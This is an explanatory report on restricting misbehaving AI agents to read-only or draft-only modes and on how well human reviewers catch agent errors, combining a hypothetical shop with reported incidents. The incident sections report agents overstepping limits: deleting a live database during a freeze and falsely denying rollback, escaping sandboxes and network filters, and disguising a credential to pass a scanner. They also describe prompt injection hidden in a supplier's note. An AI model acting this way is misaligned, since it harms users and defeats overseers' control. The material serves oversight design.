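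An agent that serves only employees can lose nearly all of its outbound routes and still be useful. A customer-facing agent needs an outbound route to answer customers, so the shop has to limit what that agent can read.

### Wrong answers that people act on

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at the ordinary price, applied well within the 90 days, and didn't get the reduction.

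The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) largely in the customer's favour. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. A company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and it owes damages to a customer who loses money by reasonably relying on a careless false statement.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another, so the link to the correct policy didn't protect Air Canada. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

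The case has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that the ruling isn't a court decision, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, so a company with better evidence might do better. It didn't produce the contract terms it relied on or give any information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

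But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, or on what the chatbot had permission to do. As far as the decision describes it, the chatbot only gave information, much like a read-only agent, and Moffatt had to request the refund on a separate form. If the shop's agent promises a customer 60 days to return a coat, the shop may have to honour that promise even if the agent can't issue refunds.

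Employees can act on an agent's bad advice, and they may hold permissions that the agent lacks. In March 2026, The Information reported that a software engineer at Meta had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* recounts that a second employee followed the advice, which set off a chain of events that opened company and user data to employees who weren't allowed to see it.

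The exposure lasted almost two hours, according to a Verge report reproduced in the AI Incident Database as *Report 7169* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It said that nobody had mishandled user data and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

Read-only mode would have prevented the post, which is a write action, but it wouldn't have corrected the advice. The engineer could have read the same answer privately and pasted it into the forum. In draft-only mode, the post would have needed the engineer's approval, which helps only if people catch errors in an agent's drafts.

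According to Futurism, Meta's spokesperson emphasised that the agent itself had made no technical changes. That is true of any read-only agent, so it is little help in judging how much damage one can do. An operator estimating that damage should consider the permissions of the people who follow the agent's advice. A wrong answer about a returns policy might cost the shop €80. The same agent could do far more harm by giving an engineer wrong instructions for configuring the customer database.

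### Information the agent keeps after losing access

In August 2026, Claire Vo, a podcast host and founder of AI products, disconnected an AI personal assistant called Instinct from her Google account. Three hours later, Instinct sent her a summary of her emails, using copies it had kept for later searches. The AI Incident Database's entry on *Instinct* records no confirmed access to Gmail after she disconnected it, and the last stored email dated from before the disconnection.

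Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?* quotes a clause in the company's terms that lets Instinct keep using indexed data from a disconnected service unless the user requests deletion. Norton sells a rival assistant. Under Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), users can disconnect Google in the settings or by asking the agent, but to remove the data it has already collected, they have to request deletion or delete their account.

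Testers may have had trouble getting their data deleted at first. *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), an anonymous post on the blog The AI Downside, reports that the assistant refused to delete another tester's Gmail records until its developers added a deletion tool after public complaints.

Even when revocation works perfectly, an agent may keep copies of data it has already retrieved. An access token that still works after a demotion eventually expires, but these copies may last indefinitely. The shop's agent could hold them in its memory, in a search index, or in its current conversation. If the agent looks up an address at 11:50 and the shop withdraws the order lookup at noon, the agent can still repeat the address at 12:10.

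To take the information away from the agent, the shop would have to end the open conversations and delete the stored copies, or at least block the agent from reading them. It should first save whatever the investigators need somewhere the agent can't reach.

Searching an index can leak less data than querying a live service because it sends fewer requests outside. But an index is a stored copy, so it can keep supplying data after the operator has disconnected the original source. An operator who uses an index for a reduced mode therefore needs a way to remove material from it quickly.

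An assistant can also use material it should never have used. Microsoft designed Copilot Chat, an assistant in its office software, to exclude protected content. But it could return text from emails that a user had written and labelled confidential, according to a Microsoft statement in Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*. Microsoft has since corrected the fault, and it said nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see. Removing Copilot's write permissions wouldn't have prevented this, because the fault was in what it read.

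### Matching the restriction to the cause

Read-only mode is enough if the misbehaviour comes from a fault in the agent's actions, but not if it comes from a fault in its reading, knowledge or instructions.

Besides Vo's case, the AI Incident Database lists a report about Instinct from the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, who found that the assistant had sent a harmless email from her account without asking. Withdrawing its permission to send would have prevented another such email, but it would not have helped Vo, who complained about what the assistant had kept.

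The shop's bad refunds could have any of several causes, and each leads to different behaviour once the agent is read-only:

| Cause of the bad refunds | What the read-only agent may still do | What else the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Actions: the agent sends each refund request twice | Answer correctly | Repair the refund process before restoring it |
| Reading: the lookup returns another customer's order | Reveal that customer's details | Withdraw the lookup and clear stored results |
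| Knowledge: the agent has the wrong returns policy | Promise refunds that the policy forbids | Correct the policy text and contact customers who got wrong answers |
| Instructions: the shop told the agent to satisfy every customer | Keep making generous promises | Rewrite the instructions |
| Instructions: an attacker hid text in a message | Leak data or mislead customers | Close outbound routes and remove the message |

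The payment records may look the same in several of these cases. To narrow down the cause, staff can give a test copy of the agent the request that led to a bad refund and the messages and records the agent read at the time. The copy should have no write tools and no live web access. If it still concludes that the customer is owed the money, the problem goes beyond the refund tool, and removing that tool won't stop the agent from promising the refund in a chat.

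A correct answer is weaker evidence because a model can respond differently to the same request, so staff should repeat the test several times and include similar requests. A fault can also have more than one cause, as at Meta, where the agent posted without approval and the post was wrong.

Even if the agent can no longer pay customers, staff shouldn't let it answer them unsupervised until they know what caused the problem. They could review each answer before it goes out, or instead send a fixed message saying that an employee will be in touch. If they suspect prompt injection, they should also cut off the agent's live web access and any lookup that gives it other customers' data.

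## Do people catch the errors in an agent's drafts?

Draft-only mode is only as safe as the employee's review, because the shop's software will send or pay whatever that employee releases. If the agent writes N drafts a day, a share e of them are seriously wrong, and reviewers stop a share c of the wrong ones, the number of bad messages that reach customers is

N × e × (1 − c)

The shop can count N and estimate e from past cases. The catch rate, c, is harder to measure, because a draft with an unnoticed error looks the same in the records as a good one. Researchers don't seem to have measured it for demoted agents. The closest evidence comes from doctors who review AI-drafted replies to patients and from programmers who approve the actions of coding agents.

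### Doctors who review AI-drafted replies

Many hospitals have an online portal where patients can message their doctors, and some now offer the doctor an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. This is very close to strict draft-only mode.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) with 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors "sent" two thirds of the faulty drafts without correcting the error. Only one doctor corrected all four.

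Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 doctors noticed that error.

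At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty draft unedited. So for each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the error in. An organization therefore can't assume that someone has checked a draft just because it was edited.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, is one likely explanation. In a survey after the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool. Biro and colleagues also suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers could miss a larger share of errors in real work, where bad drafts may be rarer. In the simulation, 22% of the drafts were faulty, but a reviewer whose agent gets 2% wrong sees only one bad draft in 50. But the doctors also knew that no patient would receive their replies, so they may have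 taken less care than usual.

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey about AI-drafted clinical documents, health professionals said they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, although 64% of all respondents had come across a clinically relevant error.

### Do drafts save time?

Field studies in hospitals have mostly measured how often doctors use the drafts and how long they take, not how many errors reach patients. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. They started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. The final message matched the draft by 10% or more in only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies.

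The drafts reduced the time clinicians spent writing but gave them more to read. Clinicians who kept much of the draft spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started from a blank page, but they took 53 seconds to begin, compared with 34. Total time was almost the same, at 153 seconds compared with 157.

NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a larger American study of more than 55,000 patient messages from 2023 and 2024. Staff started from the AI draft 19.4% of the time, which cut the median response time from 355 to 331 seconds, but the time they spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the saving. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in other hospital pilots seldom used the drafts, almost always had to edit them, and saved time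 only in some cases.

The models in these pilots are now old, but newer work isn't much more encouraging. Researchers at Dartmouth compared drafts from six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with doctors' real replies. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports their conclusion that editing a draft can take longer than writing a reply from scratch. The drafts often contained errors and unnecessary details, and many lacked a relevant follow-up question. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes the finding more cautiously, as a risk of extra editing in some cases. The researchers didn't observe doctors using the drafts at work.

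A shop that switches its agent to draft-only mode may therefore need almost as many people as it would without the agent, though its replies are probably simpler than a doctor's. If it has too few, they will be under pressure to release drafts without reading them properly. The Dutch clinicians could discard a poor draft, errors included, and write their own reply, but an employee with 400 customers waiting has less freedom to do that.

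### Approval fatigue in coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents make similar decisions far more often. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. People who answer many such requests tend to stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of requests. A few months later, in August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

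Most commands are harmless, so high approval rates don't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people catch the harmful ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

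Anthropic published these results to promote an automated check that replaces most of the requests, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Programmers protecting their own work might catch more of the dangerous commands, but they would have to catch several times as many to reach even half.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. New Claude Code users let the agent act without approval throughout about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In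 31, the approval request was uninformative, for example because it named a script without indicating what it would do. Staff can't switch off the review in draft-only mode, but they can still click "release" without reading the draft.

Reviewing finished code resembles reviewing a draft more than approving a command does. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The number of comments they wrote on the code fell by 22% over the same span.

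The fall in comments was largest among reviewers whose approval rates had risen, which suggests that at least some of them were looking less closely. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. Improvement in the agents could also explain the fall in comments, and Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality.

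A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they caught the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they had missed a defect. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed it, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Similarly, an employee at the shop might check that a refund email is polite and has the right name, but not open the order to see whether the coat was returned.

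### The four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, argue that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of their work. Their model divides a task into four stages, each of which a machine can take over to a greater or lesser degree. For the coat refund, draft-only mode divides the stages like this:

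| Stage | In the coat refund | Who does it in draft-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information acquisition | Find the order and the return | Agent |
| 2. Information analysis | Compare the return with the policy | Agent |
| 3. Decision and action selection | Choose to refund €80 | Agent proposes, employee accepts or rejects |
| 4. Action implementation | Pay the refund | Employee releases it |

A fully autonomous agent handles all four stages. Demoting it to draft-only mode returns the last stage, taking the action, to staff and makes them responsible for the third, making the decision. But the agent has already suggested a decision by the time they see the case.

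A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, mostly with students, on tasks such as air traffic control and process monitoring. With more automation, people and machines together did better at routine work (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but people did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over (−0.34).

The trade-off was sharper in six experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected an action. The correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for taking over, though the second figure is uncertain because only some of the six measured a takeover. Still, it fits the idea that people who keep choosing actions themselves are better prepared to continue without the system.

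Taking over after a failure resembles a full shutdown more than draft review, because the machine no longer helps. The meta-analysis also measured people's awareness of the situation. This measure is closer to draft review because it included whether people followed wrong advice from the machine. Awareness fell somewhat as automation increased (−0.29), but the experiments had conflicting results.

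Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in complex work. Their objection is strongest for places like control rooms, where many systems interact. Deciding refunds is simpler, but the experiments didn't involve customer service either, so the correlations suggest what might go wrong but not how often.

Staff who suddenly have to review drafts on a Friday evening may not have decided a refund themselves for months. They may have forgotten exceptions to the policy, and they haven't followed the conversations behind the drafts. The shop can prepare by having employees handle some refunds without the agent every week. When the shop demotes the agent, it should also tell staff what went wrong and which requests are affected, because if they are only told to "check these carefully", they may not know what to look for.

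It could also move the third stage back to people. The agent would present the order, the return and the relevant part of the policy without recommending a refund. The employee would choose the outcome before the agent drafted the email. This takes longer, and the agent may still select the wrong facts, but the employee would have no recommendation to approve without checking.

### What happens with 3,000 drafts a day

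Suppose a shop's agent writes 3,000 drafts a day and 2% of them, or 60, are seriously wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the bad drafts, they stop 36 and the other 24 reach customers.

But the shop demoted its agent because something had gone wrong, so the old error rate may no longer apply. If the fault raises the rate to 10%, the agent writes 300 bad drafts a day. At the same catch rate, reviewers stop 180 and 120 reach customers, twice as many as would have reached them before the fault with no review.

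The table shows the number of bad messages a day at other catch rates. The two lowest catch rates come from Biro's doctors and Anthropic's testers, whose tasks differed from the shop's.

| Share of bad drafts caught | 2% of drafts wrong | 10% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 30 |
| 60% | 24 | 120 |
| 33% | 40 | 200 |
| 14% | 52 | 258 |

Reviewers would have to catch 92% of the bad drafts to get back to 24 bad messages a day. They might catch a larger share than before, because they know the agent is faulty and errors now appear in one draft in ten instead of one in 50. But they also have five times as many drafts to correct, which leaves less time for each.

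The volume of drafts is also a problem. At the Dutch clinicians' median of 153 seconds a reply, 3,000 drafts would take roughly 128 hours, or 16 people working eight hours without a break. A shop that normally has four people on duty can't review that many drafts with the same care, especially if it has a weekend's backlog to release too.

### Better review screens

The pessimistic figures come largely from people who had poor information or too many decisions to make, and an operator can change both. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the review screen matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the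 auditor. This request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what the report contains.

Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
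| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of arranging it better is less certain, with a plausible range from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Reviewers using each of the two fullest screens approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps.

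For a refund, the equivalent screen would show the draft beside the policy, the return record, the exact amount and the account that will receive the money. The best screen added about 17 seconds to each decision compared with a short description. Over 3,000 drafts, that is 14 extra hours of work, which is worthwhile if it halves the number of bad refunds. But even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. A shop's reviewers would see bad drafts much less often, so they might be less alert.

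*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. The shop should therefore judge a new screen by how many known errors people catch with it, rather than by whether staff like it.

### Highlighting the risky fields

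The shop could highlight the parts of a draft where a mistake would do the most harm, such as the amount, the recipient and any promised date. The evidence for this is indirect. Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals when the screen showed the exact details of an action, but they didn't test highlighting separately.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that catching an error depends heavily on checking the right record. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure, and could make only a limited number of lookups in the source records. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The reviewer was an AI, and people tire and skip steps, so a shop shouldn't expect its employees to catch every error even if they open every record. But the result suggests that reading a draft without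 comparing it with the records isn't enough.

The experiment also gives a way to decide how much checking is worthwhile. It priced each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours. Nine lookups then cost 27 minutes, so checking every line pays when the error rate exceeds

27 / 600 = 4.5%

With those costs, a full check of the shop's agent would be worthwhile at a 10% error rate but not at 2%. The shop's own costs will differ, but a checking routine that was sensible before a fault may be too light afterwards if the error rate has passed the threshold. The AI reviewers checked more when told the error rate was higher, which is another reason to tell staff why the agent lost its permissions.

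Highlighting can't mark something the draft leaves out. The draft that missed the child's ketoacidosis had no wrong dose or date to highlight. So staff still have to read the customer's message, preferably before they read the agent's answer. Software can check amounts and order numbers against the records, which leaves staff more time for the message.

### Sampling and planted errors

A second person can recheck a random sample of the messages that reviewers have released. In the invented shop, about 0.8% of released messages were bad before the fault (24 of about 2,960), so a daily sample of 100 would contain no bad messages on about 44% of days. After the fault, about 4.3% were bad (120 of about 2,820), and a sample of 100 would contain none only about 1% of the time. Sampling therefore wouldn't stop many individual errors, but it would quickly reveal that the agent or the review had become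 much worse.

The shop can measure the catch rate itself by planting known errors among the drafts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes this as a test of whether a person's judgement is slipping. Anthropic's experiment worked the same way, with one planted command for each tester. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble those this agent actually makes. The software must block the planted drafts from going out even when someone releases them.

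Yu and colleagues recommend a further check on reviewers who approve a long run of submissions without objecting. The drafts may just have been good, so a long run is a reason to recheck some of them rather than to blame the reviewer.

### Limits on reviewer load

If people catch fewer errors as requests pile up, sending them every request can be worse than sending fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model in which each request uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention. In the model, extra requests past a certain point reduce safety because the reviewer starts approving automatically. This result comes from modelling, not from an experiment with people, but it is consistent with the lower catch rate that Anthropic found late in its sessions.

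Asking people for fewer, larger decisions can reduce the load. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably rejected a plan because they preferred a different one, not because they found an error, but the rejections suggest that people read plans. The shop could put the coat refund, the order change and the email to the customer on one screen, so that an employee decides the whole case at once.

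Another option is to let the agent do some things without review. According to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), confining Claude Code to a sandbox and automatically approving its actions there cut permission requests by 84%. The protection then depends on someone having set up the sandbox correctly. In the shop, the agent might keep permission to edit delivery notes while a person reviews every refund, provided the fault doesn't also affect the notes.

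Rotating staff between reviewing and other work may also help. Yu and colleagues and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* both propose this, although neither tested it. If there still aren't enough reviewers, the shop can cap the number of drafts. For example, staff might review 1,000 a day, while the other 2,000 customers get a fixed message saying that a person will reply later. If 10% of drafts are wrong and the extra time per draft raises the catch rate to 80%, 20 bad messages would go out each day instead of 120, but two thirds of the customers would have to wait.

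## When have companies restricted an agent instead of stopping it?

Public examples are rare. A company that briefly withdraws an agent's permission to issue refunds has little reason to announce it, so the known cases are mostly ones that embarrassed someone, disrupted paying customers or happened at AI developers under political scrutiny. Most of the details come from the companies, and none of them has published a comparison with what a full shutdown would have done. The cases therefore give some idea of what companies restrict and why, but not of how often restricting an agent works.

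### Replit's planning mode

Replit sells an agent that builds software from written requests. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying it out. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. A "code and action freeze" was supposed to be in force, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

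Nobody demoted the agent during the incident. Afterwards, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. He also promised a "planning/chat-only mode" in which customers could discuss their projects without risking their code. Separating the databases addresses the deletion more directly. A planning mode would have helped only if Lemkin had switched it on first, and even then the agent could have given him the false advice about recovery.

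According to Replit's *Plan Mode*, the agent in this mode currently answers questions, discusses designs and writes an ordered list of tasks, but doesn't change the app's code or data. Users select it from a menu next to the chat box. The default is Build mode, in which the agent makes changes.

The customer chooses this way of working, so it is not an emergency demotion. It is also looser than draft-only mode, because after the user clicks "Start building" once, the agent switches to Build mode by itself and begins all the approved tasks.

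Replit doesn't explain in its documentation whether software blocks changes in Plan mode or the agent is only told not to make them. Lemkin's experience suggests that customers should ask. To use the mode as an emergency control, Replit would also need to let a monitor or a staff member impose it, and to prevent users from leaving it with one click.

### Grok without text

Also in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to users of the social network X, posted antisemitic messages, including praise for Hitler. xAI deleted posts, and according to news reports at the time, Grok temporarily answered with images instead of text.

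xAI restricted Grok deliberately during an incident, which is closer to a demotion than anything Replit did. But its problem differed from the shop's because Grok did its damage through its answers, so taking away tools such as search would not have helped. Limiting Grok to image replies kept it partly in service, although an image can be offensive too. xAI also changed Grok's instructions at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much the restriction itself helped.

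### Two accidental demotions at OpenAI

OpenAI has twice removed permissions from customers' ChatGPT workspaces by mistake. For the customers, the effect was similar to having an agent demoted without warning, although no agent had misbehaved in either case.

The first accident happened on 2 October 2025. OpenAI's *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* (2025) attributes it to a bulk update of permission data that gave every Enterprise and Edu workspace a highly restrictive role. The role overrode existing permissions, so some users lost agent mode, web search, Deep Research, the coding agent Codex, and connections to outside tools.

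| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:47 | The incident begins |
| 12:28 | OpenAI detects it |
| 14:11 | OpenAI deploys a corrected configuration |
| 18:19 | All features work again |

OpenAI took 41 minutes to notice the problem and another 1 hour 43 minutes to deploy the correction. (It also says it deployed a fix within the first hour, which contradicts its own timeline.) Most users were without the features for a little over two hours. Full recovery took four more hours because some caches, which are temporary copies of data, still held the wrong permissions after the source was corrected. Staff had to run a script by hand across all the workspace clusters. In a deliberate demotion, a delay like this would leave the agent with its old permissions, as Microsoft's slow updates can.

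Although the mistaken change was far too restrictive overall, it also made ChatGPT Record, which records and transcribes speech, available in some workspaces that had disabled it. OpenAI doesn't say how many workspaces were affected or whether anybody used the feature while it was wrongly available. Anyone who demotes an agent by assigning it a ready-made role should check which permissions the role adds as well as which it removes.

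The second accident was closer to read-only mode. In 2026, OpenAI announced that write actions for some workspace connectors, the links between ChatGPT and services such as email, "were automatically disabled". The notice mentions no problem with reading. Pingoru's *Partial Disruption of ChatGPT Workspace Connector Write Actions* (2026), an outside monitoring site's copy of the incident record, dates the announcement to 29 April at 21:59 UTC and the recovery to 5 May at 17:00 UTC, almost six days later. The fault may have started before the announcement.

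Not all customers had to wait that long, because workspace administrators could turn the write permissions back on by hand in the connector settings. An administrator who had earlier disabled some write actions on purpose would have had to remember which ones, or risk turning those back on too.

OpenAI's notice gives no cause, number of workspaces or measure of harm. For several days, the affected organisations ran assistants that could probably read their systems but not change them. This was close to the experiment that researchers haven't done. It would be useful to know how many users noticed at once, and how many believed for a while that ChatGPT had updated a record when it hadn't.

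### How AI developers restricted their own models in 2026

In the other documented cases, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted models that their own staff were using, training or testing. Some of these decisions stopped a model completely, and others removed only part of what it could do.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What it kept or restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July | OpenAI | All internal use of a long-running model | Limited use, under closer monitoring |
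| 23 July | Anthropic | All cybersecurity evaluations | Nothing in that category at first |
| Summer | OpenAI | Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | A more limited way to execute code, then individual runs |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Apparently, use without tools |
| October | Anthropic | Live internet access in internal evaluations | The evaluations themselves |

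No customer was waiting for a refund in any of these cases, so the companies had more freedom to stop work than a shop would. Their models were also actively searching for ways around restrictions, which is a harder problem than an agent misreading a returns policy.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. A few staff were using it under monitoring when it began behaving in ways that hadn't appeared in earlier tests.

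In one evaluation, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, an internal chat service, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its submission. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

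In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner, and openly explained this as it did it. OpenAI then paused all internal access. During the pause, it turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

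Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried to connect to some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

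OpenAI stopped the model completely, then brought it back cautiously. The company doesn't say when the pause began, how long it lasted or which permissions changed. Access had also been limited before the pause, so the model may have come back with all its old tools, but supervision clearly increased. In Safin and Balta's terms, the model certainly lost some autonomy, but it may not have lost any agency.

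A weakness of this arrangement is that the user who decides whether an alarm was false also wants the task finished. At the invented shop, the equivalent would be letting customers approve their own refunds, although OpenAI's staff presumably have more reason to be careful.

### Two more restrictions at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters, but only for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

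OpenAI then restored a "more limited and secure path" for executing code and went through the remaining work one item at a time. Some jobs resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving its Astra models were still on hold, and OpenAI was prioritizing safety and alignment research in the move to more secure systems. Separately, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

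Of the OpenAI cases, this one is closest to demotion. The company chose what to stop based on capabilities, and restored a narrower version of one ability before the full one. It says the security work was costly and delayed research, but gives no figures. It also says only that limited code execution returned "fairly quickly", so other companies can't use the case to estimate how long such a step takes.

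The next restriction followed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. Read literally, the pause still allowed people to use these models for plain text, the lowest of Safin and Balta's five levels of agency.

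The incident also shows that replacing the live web with saved pages, as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does, keeps data in only if the network blocks everything else. OpenAI planned to continue the pause until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for other gaps.

By 23 October, OpenAI was describing how it would resume training frontier models with stronger defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company had used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. These tests covered escapes from virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), unexpected routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. A shop that blocks its agent from issuing refunds doesn't need to test the block this hard, but a company with a very capable agent probably shouldn't rely on a restriction that nobody has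 tried to break.

### Anthropic's two responses

Anthropic stopped one group of tests completely in July and took a more selective approach in October. On 23 July, it began to review transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, found some in which Claude might have reached the internet, and halted all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The incidents involved three models, and the earliest happened in April, months before Anthropic discovered it.

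The October case involved less serious behaviour, which Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups into four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

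Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that one of Anthropic's agents sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. In response, Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents.

Most of these agents were supposed to be looking things up, but they used the web to fill in a form and run commands on somebody else's server. Restricting email, file edits and payments would not have prevented any of this. Cutting off the live web removes the route that all four kinds of behaviour used and lets the evaluations continue, although it makes a test of web research less realistic.

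The July decision halted everything within one category of tests, while the October decision removed one ability from every internal evaluation. Because they differ in breadth, the two responses don't form a simple scale, with a full stop for serious incidents and a partial one for milder incidents. Anthropic also made the return of live access depend on its own confidence rather than a date or a published test, so outsiders can't judge whether it has met the condition.

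### OpenAI's work on automatic shutdown

OpenAI is also developing ways to stop an agent completely without waiting for a person. It told two members of Congress that its engineers were working on "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Axios quotes the company's goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

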